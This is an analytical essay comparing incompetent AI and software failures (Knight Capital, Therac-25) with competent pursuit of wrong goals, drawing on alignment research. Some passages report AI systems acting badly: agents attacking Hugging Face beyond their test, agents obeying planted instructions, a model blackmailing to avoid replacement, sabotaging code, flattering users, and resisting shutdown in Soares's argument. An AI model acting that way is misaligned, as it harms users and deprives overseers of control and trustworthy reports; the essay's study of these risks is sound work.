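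How easy the failure is to notice depends on whether a clinic's photographs include rulers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 lesions are malignant, and that doctors place a ruler beside 90% of the malignant ones and 10% of the others. A program that looks only for rulers is right 90% of the time. In a clinic that measures every lesion, it labels them all malignant and is right only 20% of the time, so the staff would soon notice. In a clinic that never uses rulers, it labels every lesion harmless and misses every cancer, but it is still right 80% of the time, so the staff might mistake the failure for a modest drop in quality.

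Doctors' pen marks can cause similar errors. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier study in which a classifier rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when the skin beside them was marked. These false alarms significantly worsened its measured performance. This supports Hadshar's point, but the researchers still had to compare moles with and without markings to find the cause.

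Her review also describes a flawed system that did reach patients. A healthcare screening program deployed in 2019 used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how sick the patient was. Because the health system spent less on Black patients, the program rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more underlying chronic illnesses. Its developers had specified the wrong goal, and a program like this can predict costs accurately and still misjudge which patients are sickest.

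Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Partly because of these good results, OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off and there was no test specifically for sycophancy. The release finished on a Friday. Wide use had made the problem clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began a full rollback on Monday.

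Hadshar's objection is weaker for the general-purpose agents of 2026, because they can do something unwanted and still complete their assigned task. *No More, No Less* (2026) planted instructions in agents' working environments, some relevant to the task and some irrelevant. Agents often followed both kinds, so a test that checked only whether they had finished the user's task would have missed the unwanted action. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent tested but followed the intended limits comparatively poorly, while Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly as well at following them as it did on capability. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could already produce the answers their test asked for.

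Somebody eventually noticed all of these cases, so they can't show how many wrong goals remain hidden. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which is sceptical of catastrophic misalignment, accepts that some wrong goals will escape detection but calls for further evidence that they could lead to catastrophe. To pass careful tests, a system must behave acceptably in every situation they cover, which limits the harm it can do in those situations but not in untested ones.

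### Choosing the wrong repair

People may notice that a system has failed but misjudge why. The essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child who is wearing a hat. The drone may have bad aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore one and every civilian was bareheaded. If engineers improve the drone's aim when the real problem is what it learned to target, it will hit more people in hats.

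The essay argues that people make this mistake about language models too. Models invent facts partly because training rewards guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right then earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Teaching the model more facts reduces how often it has to guess, but guessing still pays. Deducting a third of a point for wrong answers would bring the average for this guess down to zero:

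$$0.25\times1-0.75\times\tfrac13=0.$$

Any less promising guess would then cost points.

Mehta tried to improve coding agents by making them explain the bug before editing any code, which should have helped if they were merely careless. This raised GPT-5's success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0% and slightly lowered Claude's. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%. These prompts didn't correct the misreadings, but this doesn't show whether the cause was a lack of skill or a learned habit of submitting something plausible.

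The opposite mistake is to assume that every bad outcome comes from a wrong goal. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that this makes "misalignment" a catch-all explanation for failure. A system can cause harm by accident while pursuing the intended goal, or happen to cause none while pursuing a wrong one. A commenter on the drone essay similarly asked why an ordinary software bug wouldn't count as misalignment if the word is used so broadly.

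Investigators can better identify the cause of an error by testing what it depends on. If the drone's mistakes depend on distance and poor light, its aim or vision is probably at fault. If they depend on hats, improving its aim won't help. With language models, researchers often have to infer the cause from long records of an agent's actions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures into categories, such as calling a tool incorrectly, pursuing the wrong objective, or submitting an answer despite explicit evidence that it was wrong. The model's classifications agreed closely when it repeated the work. Because it could have made the same errors each time, the researchers also had people review random samples of its classifications.

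## Is incompetence really self-limiting when the stakes are high?

Engineers can diagnose incompetence correctly and still be too late to prevent the damage. The argument's third premise states that incompetent failures limit their own damage, although Christiano conceded that they may be disastrous when the stakes are high. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is a clear case of such a self-limiting failure, and it meets three conditions:

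- The failed action does little harm.
- Anyone can see that the robot has failed.
- There is time to switch it off before it does more.

The robot does little harm because it lacks skill. Whether anyone notices and reacts in time depends mostly on the people around it.

Two well-documented accidents show what can happen when a condition is missing. Both involved ordinary software that nobody had trained, so neither system could have learned a wrong goal.

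### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, the broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. That July, it installed new code for its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what followed in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

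The missed server still contained a routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the shares to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on August 1, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

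In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up holding about \$3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about \$3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost over \$460 million.

That is roughly \$115 per trade, so each failed action did little harm. The failure was also visible. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a \$2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the router. The account also combined trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from.

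Knight had too little time to correct the error. The router made about 89,000 trades a minute, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it. Staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused those servers to start Power Peg too. The SEC observes that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

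Incompetence limits damage only if the system lacks a skill it needs to do harm. The router could no longer count shares, but it could still trade them as well as before.

### Six radiation overdoses

In the second accident, a single failed action could kill. The Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam or deeper ones with X-rays. The X-ray mode needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, and a turntable moved equipment into the beam's path to convert it to X-rays and weaken it. If the strong beam came on without that equipment in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

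*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of which were fatal. AECL, the manufacturer, had installed only 11 of the machines. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent overdoses. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

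In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. The software took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets but checked for edits only while setting the first one, so it could miss a fast typist's correction. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue.

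The operator didn't know the patient was already getting up to find help, because the room's video monitor was unplugged and its audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. He died from complications five months later.

Lack of skill could not limit the harm here, because the machine's designers had already built a beam strong enough to kill, and every X-ray treatment used it. The argument's first premise, that competent agents can reach bad states that incompetent ones can't, is much weaker when somebody else has already done most of the work needed to reach the bad state.

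Nobody could have stopped the beam in time, but there were weeks or months between accidents in which to withdraw the machine. AECL and the hospitals didn't use that time because they didn't believe the machine was at fault:

- In June 1985, a patient in Georgia told the technician, "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible.
- After an overdose in Ontario that July, AECL suspected a faulty switch. It couldn't reproduce the fault, yet it claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.
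- Staff in Yakima, Washington, later cited this claim to explain why they hadn't suspected the machine when a patient developed a strange burn that December.
- After the first Tyler accident, AECL told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7, and four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error, which required them to edit the prescription very quickly. By then, five patients had received overdoses, the first of them ten months earlier. The sixth overdose came in January 1987, eight months after US regulators declared the machine defective.

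The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. He eventually found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the error, and that protective circuits then prevented the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 lacked those circuits, and the same error killed patients. This is strong evidence that how much harm an incompetent failure does depends on what surrounds the system as well as on the incompetence itself.

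Suppose a coding agent mistakes a company's live database for a test copy and deletes it. Deleting a database takes one command and far less skill than building it. If the company keeps a recent backup where the agent can't reach it, restoring the data may take an afternoon. If the only backup is in storage that the agent can also erase, the company may go out of business. The "industrial accidents" that *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts could be of this kind.

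A system may not have safeguards that work independently of its software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson notes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Harm from AI that doesn't work

Failures can also continue for years because the people they harm can't stop them. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a Michigan system called MIDAS that falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, presumably knew at once that the system was wrong about him, but he couldn't switch it off. He had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

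Those in charge may also notice a failure and not act on it. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

Raji and colleagues studied such failures using a database of over 800 incidents and controversies collected by journalism professionals. They selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology said to use AI or data caused harm by failing. They sorted the causes into four groups: impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a person's face; engineering failures; failures that appear after deployment; and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do. One type of engineering failure, missing safety features, would include the failures of both Knight's router and the Therac-25.

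Raji and colleagues use these cases to criticize research on AI risk. They argue that people who worry about an AI system pursuing a badly chosen objective assume the industry can build systems that reliably pursue any objective at all. They also call the fear of losing control of an intelligent agent extremely premature. That claim was easier to defend in 2022 than after the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents worked skilfully towards an end that OpenAI didn't want. But their doubt about reliability is still justified, since in 2026 the coding agents in *FeatureArc* still missed nearly all of their own earlier errors.

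The 283 cases show that incompetent systems have harmed many people, but they don't show how often such systems fail or whether wrong goals do more damage. Journalists hear about only some failures, and many harms, such as a wrongful arrest, are hard to value in money.

Some of the cases may also be examples of competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Raji and colleagues include hospital algorithms that put healthy patients ahead of sick ones. These algorithms may have had a wrong goal, like the screening program that used costs as a proxy for illness.

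Ordinary software raises a similar difficulty. Leveson and Turner call the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as conditions the designers forgot to consider. Software that correctly implements a flawed requirement resembles a system trained on a flawed reward, but it normally doesn't search for new ways to satisfy the requirement, so it has little optimization strength.

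Governments have started to treat such failures as a separate risk. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes a section on general-purpose AI products that don't work as people expect. It warns that problems may appear only in real use, so even an informative test beforehand isn't enough to show what a product can do.

### The cost of a million actions

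Either incompetence or a wrong goal could do more harm, depending on how often each causes losses and how large they are. Suppose an incompetent system takes a million actions and fails visibly once in every 10,000, at \$100,000 per failure. Its 100 failures cost \$10 million. Another system takes the same number of actions and makes no visible mistakes, but it pursues a wrong goal that costs \$1 per action, or \$1 million in total. If greater skill raises the cost of the wrong goal to \$100 per action, the total becomes \$100 million.

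This assumes that both systems complete all million actions. In practice, people might switch off the incompetent system after a few expensive failures. Let $c$ be the average cost per action and $N$ the number of actions before somebody stops the system. The wrong goal does more harm if

$$c_{\text{goal}}\,N_{\text{goal}} > c_{\text{incompetence}}\,N_{\text{incompetence}} .$$

| System | Average cost per action | Actions before it stops | Total cost |
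|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent, and nobody intervenes | \$10 | 1,000,000 | \$10 million |
| Incompetent, stopped after three failures | \$10 | About 30,000 | \$300,000 |
| Wrong goal, unnoticed | \$1 | 1,000,000 | \$1 million |
| Wrong goal pursued with more skill, unnoticed | \$100 | 1,000,000 | \$100 million |

With these numbers, the \$1 wrong goal does more total harm than incompetence if it runs more than ten times as long before anyone discovers it. So the argument can hold even if a wrong goal does little harm per action, as long as wrong goals are much harder to notice.

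$N$ is a number of actions, so the system's speed matters as much as its operators' vigilance. If the incompetent system acts once a minute, it first fails after about a week on average, and its operators have about another week to respond before the next failure. If it acted as fast as Knight's system traded, it would fail about nine times a minute, and a ten-minute delay in responding would cost about \$9 million.

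The comparison depends on the system's authority, which affects how much each failure costs. If a company lets the incompetent system approve payments ten times as large, each failure might cost \$1 million. The total would rise to \$100 million, the same as for the skilled system with the wrong goal, even though the incompetent system would be no less competent than before.

Stopping a system after its first failure is no help if that failure is the disaster. Suppose an incompetent system has a one-in-ten-million chance per action of causing a \$1 billion loss and otherwise works perfectly. The average cost is again \$100 per action. Over a million actions, though, the chance that the disaster happens at all is

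$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.095 .$$

About nine times out of ten, the system would finish with a perfect record, and its operators would have no reason to think it was dangerous.

### Why errors may still do less damage

Someone defending the third premise could reply that error is still limited in ways that the competent pursuit of a wrong goal isn't. One limit is how much control people have given the system. Knight's router could lose a lot of money because it had access to the market, but it had no tendency to seek access to anything else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached systems far outside their test. This limit seems to deserve more weight than the others because it is the clearest difference between the two failures. But it doesn't guarantee small losses when people give a system a lot of control at the start.

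Errors also aren't aimed at the worst outcome. Knight lost about 7% of the roughly \$6.65 billion in unwanted positions it took on, and its trades moved prices against some other investors and in favour of others. Software with the same access but designed to ruin Knight might well have done worse. This limits the harm less when a dangerous state is one step from normal operation, as in the Therac-25, because an error can then easily lead to it.

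The defender can add that people know how to reduce error through redundancy and practice. If each check misses 1 in 100 errors, two independent checks miss 1 in 10,000. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have averted Knight's accident. Months before the deaths in Tyler, a consultant in Ontario recommended adding a separate device to verify the position of the Therac-25's turntable, but AECL didn't install one at the time.

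Redundancy is much less effective when the checks share a weakness. The Therac-25's software both positioned the turntable and checked its position, so one fault could affect the positioning and the check.

Experience with a system can also fail to reveal rare faults. The Tyler hospital had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 before the first accident there. With 95% confidence, 500 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%. AECL's safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but it gave no justification for the number and apparently left out software errors.

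Organizations can also learn too narrow a lesson from a mistake. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly \$7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce real quotes. Knight fixed that system but didn't broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A rule requiring brokers to have controls against such orders was already in force, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. Knight later agreed to pay \$12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

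### Better systems get harder tasks

Practice reduces failures most reliably when the work stays the same, but people tend to give better systems harder work. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step succeeds, and a system gets each step right 99% of the time. On tasks of 100 steps, it succeeds about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. Its developers then cut the error rate per step to a tenth. On the same tasks, it would now succeed about 90% of the time. But if its users move on to tasks of 1,000 steps, its success rate is

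$$0.999^{1000}\approx0.37 ,$$

which is no better than before, and the longer tasks probably matter more.

The failure rate therefore depends on how the tasks people give a system compare with what it can do reliably. METR, for example, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length can keep growing while the model still fails at half the tasks of that length. A company that gave its agents only tasks well below their limit would see far fewer failures but get less use out of them.

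People may also remove safeguards as they come to trust a system. Anyone judging the Therac software by the Therac-20's record would have thought it safe, because that machine's protective circuits had prevented the software's worst error from hurting anyone.

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this reasoning to systems far more capable than people. In the comments, the post's author argues that practical skill comes mostly from trying things and failing. A superintelligence attempting something radically new would have no existing knowledge to rely on, so it might kill people by accident, for instance in an experiment with advanced physics. The author presents this as a danger in addition to deliberate harm. Mistakes might also spoil a superintelligence's plan to kill everyone, but the author expects that protection to be small and brief, because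 the system would soon be able to carry out such a plan easily.

One commenter thought that a superintelligence would make almost no mistakes because it could test its plans in simulation first. It could build the simulations from many identical parts, such as atoms, and would need relatively little data to get them right because every part follows the same rules. This argument assumes that the real world has the same structure as the simulation. AECL made a more modest version of this assumption when it relied on extensive testing with a hardware simulator in its safety analysis. The testing evidently didn't reveal what would happen when a practised operator corrected a typing error within a few seconds. A superintelligence would presumably simulate far more than AECL did, but it would still have to know what to include.

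The same commenter made an exception for systems even smarter than the one running the simulation, because simulating such a system would amount to building it. A clever but unwise superintelligence might therefore build a successor whose goals conflicted with its own, in which case a lapse in competence would create a competent system with a wrong goal.

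## Does greater robustness make the remaining goal errors more dangerous?

After accidents like those at Knight Capital and in Tyler, engineers usually try to make systems more robust, so that they keep working in unfamiliar conditions. This is an improvement if a system has the right goal, but if the goal is wrong, greater robustness may remove the incompetence that was keeping the damage small.

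### Skills and goals as separate quantities

In his 2019 note, Mikulik proposed treating robustness as two quantities. Engineers often treat it as a single number, the difference between a system's scores in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Mikulik's first quantity is capability robustness, the degree to which a system's skills survive distribution shift. The second is the degree to which its goal still matches the intended goal after the shift. He concluded that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations than to competently pursue the wrong objective.

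Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The town wants a steady water supply, but it also wants the reservoir to have room for floodwater. All the training data come from dry years, when a fuller reservoir was always better, so the system may have learned the goal of keeping the reservoir full. Then a wet year arrives. With invented numbers, a reservoir at the level the town wants is worth 10, and one that is full to the brim before a storm is worth −50. If the system misses the level it was aiming for, the water ends up somewhere harmless but not very useful, worth 0. A skilled system hits its target 90% of the time, and an unskilled one 20%. The average results are:

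| Goal | Unskilled | Skilled |
|---|---|---|
| The level the town wants | 2 | 9 |
| A full reservoir | −10 | −45 |

Greater skill improves the average result when the goal is right (top row) but worsens it when the goal is wrong (bottom row), so the order of repairs matters. If engineers start with an unskilled system that has the wrong goal and correct the goal first, the average result goes from −10 to 2 and then to 9. If they improve its skills first, it goes from −10 to −45 before reaching 9, and a storm may arrive before they correct the goal. They may well improve skills first, because missed targets are easier to see than a wrong goal.

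The table assumes that a miss is harmless. More generally, let $q$ be the chance that the system achieves what it is aiming for, $V$ the value of that outcome and $F$ the value of a miss. The average result is

$$qV+(1-q)F,$$

so more skill helps whenever $V$ is greater than $F$, even if $V$ is terrible. If a miss could burst the dam and was worth −100, the system with the wrong goal would average −90 when unskilled and −55 when skilled. Confusion is preferable only where confused behaviour does less harm than the wrong goal would. In a machine like the Therac-25, it might not.

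Mikulik acknowledged that neither quantity had an obvious measure. Behaviour alone often fits several combinations of skill and goal. A robot that plans its route badly may end up in the wrong corner of a room, and an observer who assumed it had planned perfectly would conclude that the corner was its goal. Researchers can sometimes tell poor skill from a wrong goal by giving the system a little more training or changing its instructions.

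### A planner with a biased reward model

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why better skills can make a wrong goal worse, using an agent that keeps its knowledge and its goal in separate parts. A transition model, $p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state of the world, $s_t$, from the previous state and the agent's action. A reward model, $p(r_t\mid s_t)$, predicts how much reward that state will bring. The agent learns both from experience. They describe how PlaNet, an agent from 2018, uses such models to choose an action:

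1. It generates many possible sequences of actions.
2. It uses the transition model to predict where each sequence would lead.
3. It uses the reward model to estimate the total reward along the way.
4. It refines its plans in light of these estimates.

At the dam, the transition model would predict how rain and gate settings change the water level. Improving it would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, since the agent would misjudge the level less often. But if the reward model systematically overrates a full reservoir, better predictions also help the agent fill the reservoir to the brim. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures which normally improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal has misgeneralized.

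The argument is most convincing when the two models are separate, because improving the rainfall forecast then leaves the reward model unchanged. Many systems, including the CoinRun agent and language models, don't have this division. Training that improves a single network's skills may also change whatever goal it has, for better or worse. Ngo and colleagues think such a network could still plan towards goals represented inside it, but they say how far existing networks do this is an open question.

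### Do skills or goals carry further?

If training changes a system's capabilities and alignment together, the danger depends on which holds up better in new situations. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that capabilities generalize further. He imagines a company that trains AI systems to let certain characters remove them from games, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. This works until one system becomes able to master fields far outside its training, a change Soares calls a "sharp left turn". Its habits of accurate thinking still work in the new fields, but it stops being willing to be shut down, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal it might have.

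Soares's reason is that a system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks. A system that has learned some of these lessons tends to learn the rest. But the lessons don't determine which goals the system pursues, and he sees no equally strong tendency for it to adopt the goals its designers want.

His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky puts this in terms of feedback, in a passage quoted by Steven Byrnes (2025) in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. When a system has a wrong belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but there is no similar feedback for a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. If the dam's controller predicts that the water will rise by two metres and it rises by three, the gauge reveals the mistake, but no gauge reading can show that a full reservoir is the wrong goal. Even after a flood, the controller's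 reward model would give the full reservoir a high score, so a person would have to supply the correction.

Soares cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it gave people drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that used to help their genes spread. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they still didn't want to spread their genes as widely as possible, and they invented condoms.

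Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, replies that humanity's sudden leap in ability had causes specific to evolution. In Byrnes's summary, Pope thinks people pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more knowledge. Language models already absorb knowledge this way, so he sees no reason to expect another such leap. This objection is stronger against the prediction of a sudden change than against the claim about goals, because a system could acquire new skills gradually and still use them for something its designers didn't want.

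Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, defends the opposite view. He argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Human writing contains a great deal of discussion of values, so a language model learns about them along with everything else. A system that can't tell whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad, but no rule that simple exists for acting skilfully under uncertainty. Byrnes illustrates the view by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is certainly against one. An AI system that learned its preferences from people could likewise have sensible preferences about things far beyond its abilities.

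Millidge also points out that developers often build a reward model by adding a small component to a large language model, which suggests to him that judging is easy. But this component uses the large model's internal representation of the text, so the large model may already have done most of the computation needed to judge it.

A bigger difficulty is that most of these reasons concern whether a system can recognize what people value, while Soares worries about what it will pursue. He expects capable systems to answer moral questions well but doesn't find this reassuring. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that doesn't work purely by planning. He also concedes that a reward model may fail when a much more powerful policy optimizes directly against it. Gao and colleagues observed something similar when they optimized answers against their proxies.

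### Byrnes's reconciliation

Byrnes thinks the two sides make different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. If people are involved at almost every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it comes up, and the system's preferences can keep pace with its skills. People were using language models roughly this way when he wrote his review in January 2025.

Byrnes expects later systems to generate ideas, select the ones that make sense and keep building on them without human involvement. Such a system would create its own distribution shift. As an analogy, he imagines a designer who made humans 100,000 years ago and gave them drives that made sense for life in Africa at the time. She returns today to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Human brains have hardly changed, but people's discoveries have given them choices she never planned for. Experiments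 and logic corrected people's beliefs along the way, but nothing similar kept their desires in line with her intentions.

A reader objected that AI companies give their models a much more detailed account of human values than this designer gave people, including case law, philosophy and millions of personal anecdotes. The reader also expected progress to be gradual enough for developers to correct mistakes between models. Byrnes answered that the change he is worried about hasn't happened yet, so the good behaviour of current models can't show what will happen afterwards. He leans towards pessimism but isn't confident.

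A weakness of this position is that so little present evidence could count against it. Soares admits this about his own view, saying that people who doubt it now will probably still doubt it when it is too late. But Byrnes's condition may soon be met. The agents that attacked Hugging Face eighteen months after his review shared discoveries and built on them without supervision, though only briefly and on a narrow problem.

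### Why make systems more robust anyway?

One reason is that fragile systems already do serious harm, and leaving them all fragile in case some have wrong goals would allow more of that harm.

Training on more varied situations can also correct a system's goal, as it did in CoinRun when the researchers moved the coin in 2% of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested goals and skills separately in their maze games. In the two games about finding cheese, agents did well on ordinary levels, where the proxy and the intended goal agree, no matter how many training levels put the two in conflict. Adding conflicting levels therefore improved the agents' goals without obviously weakening their skills. Agents that still failed on those levels generally kept enough skill to pursue the proxy, so they had not simply become confused.

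In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on a more diverse set of features went on to pursue more goals, so variety doesn't always simplify what an agent pursues. The order of training also mattered, and a goal learned early can apparently interfere with a later correction. If an agent first learned to seek red squares and then red crosses, for example, the experiments suggest that the second stage would strengthen its attraction to red, and that it would come to value crosses much less than if its first goal had shared nothing with the second.

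Better understanding may also help a system work out what people meant. A dam controller that knows only about water levels can't infer why the town wants empty space in its reservoir, but one that knows what floods do to houses has the information to do so. Whether it uses that information depends on its goal, so this benefit requires Millidge to be right about goals as well as judgment.

### Experiments on skills and goals together

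Two OpenAI experiments from 2026 tested how far training aimed at one of the two quantities affects the other.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes close to testing what happens when developers improve skills alone. The researchers prepared three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on 230,000 about AI systems behaving badly, and left the third unchanged. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

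Scores on the conversational tests of alignment improved during the skills training, with one exception. By the end, the versions trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same on most of these tests and on a set of tests in which they acted as agents. If more skill simply amplified a model's existing tendencies, the version trained on bad behaviour should have become worse instead.

This is some evidence that skills and goals don't improve separately in language models. But many of the tests partly measure skill, since a model can't reliably follow a written rule it doesn't understand. The exception was a scenario that gives the model a strong incentive to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Blackmail is much closer to the competent pursuit of a wrong goal than an unhelpful or inaccurate answer is. A rising average could hide a worsening tendency of the kind Mikulik worried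 about.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, targeted a model's goals. They replaced 5% of its reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded it for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. It did better than a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and beneficial behaviour. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

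The model's score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on difficult science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on software engineering tasks, so developers don't always have to give up skill to improve a model's goal.

Rewarding the beneficial traits produced significant gains on seven of ten representative tests, while rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gain on any of them. Variety in the training data was evidently not enough if the reward didn't distinguish the intended behaviour from its alternatives.

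Some of the improvement came from the new model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But among prompts that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good behaviour by training models to give bad medical advice. On a test of general misalignment, their model's score fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet received any reinforcement learning. That comparison can't show whether rewarding good traits made the difference or whether reinforcement learning makes behaviour in general harder to change. If reinforcement learning does have that general effect, it could also make a wrong goal harder to correct. The researchers warn against locking in undesirable traits.

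How developers teach good behaviour may matter too. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved a model's alignment on new tests more than demonstrations alone did. This fits the idea that understanding helps a system generalize its goals. But leading models still sometimes use their skills for things their developers don't want. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which models acting as agents sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Case studies don't show how common such behaviour is, but they are a reason not to rely on average scores.

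### Skills alone, or goals too?

None of these experiments shows that robustness is always safe or always dangerous. At the dam, the answer depends on what the engineers change. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that the controller has learned the intended goal and a 30% chance that it wants a full reservoir. With the values used earlier, and misses again worth 0, their options are:

| Change | Chance of the intended goal | Chance of hitting the target | Average result |
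|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | −1.6 |
| Better rainfall forecasts | 70% | 90% | −7.2 |
| Training on wet years as well as dry ones | 90% | 90% | 3.6 |

Better forecasts improve only the controller's skills, so they make the average result worse. They would make it better if the engineers were already at least 84% sure that the controller had the intended goal. Training on wet years can improve both the skills and the goal, provided that the reward in those years penalizes a full reservoir. If this training raises the chance of the intended goal from 70% to above about 80%, the town is better off than with the unskilled controller.

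The engineers could check which kind of improvement they have made by running the controller in simulated wet years before and after the change. They would need to record both the water level it aims for and how accurately it reaches that level. If it has become more accurate but still aims for the brim, only its skills have improved.

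## Can fail-safe design stop a competent system with a wrong goal?

If the engineers at the dam can't tell whether the controller has the right goal, they could still try to make it stop before it does much damage. Fail-safe design aims to do this by putting a system into a state that does little harm when a fault is detected. In a related approach, graceful degradation, faults make a system lose function gradually instead of failing suddenly or totally. The railway air brake illustrates both.

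### A brake that applies itself

In the simplest air brake, the locomotive sends compressed air through a pipe to press the brakes against the wheels. If a hose bursts, the air escapes and the brakes don't work. In George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off, and every car carries its own tank of compressed air. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each car lets air from the tank apply the brakes, so a train that bursts a hose or breaks in two stops by itself.

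The design has three parts:

- a fault signal, which is the fall in pressure
- a safe state, which is a stationary train
- a mechanism that the fault can't disable, which is the tank and valve on each car

The brake also degrades gracefully, since a train with one faulty valve can still brake with its other cars.

Graceful degradation gives little protection against a wrong goal. It preserves as much function as possible when something fails, but a competent system with a wrong goal hasn't lost any function. Backup sensors might even keep the dam's controller filling the reservoir after a fault that would otherwise have stopped it.

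### A fault without a signal

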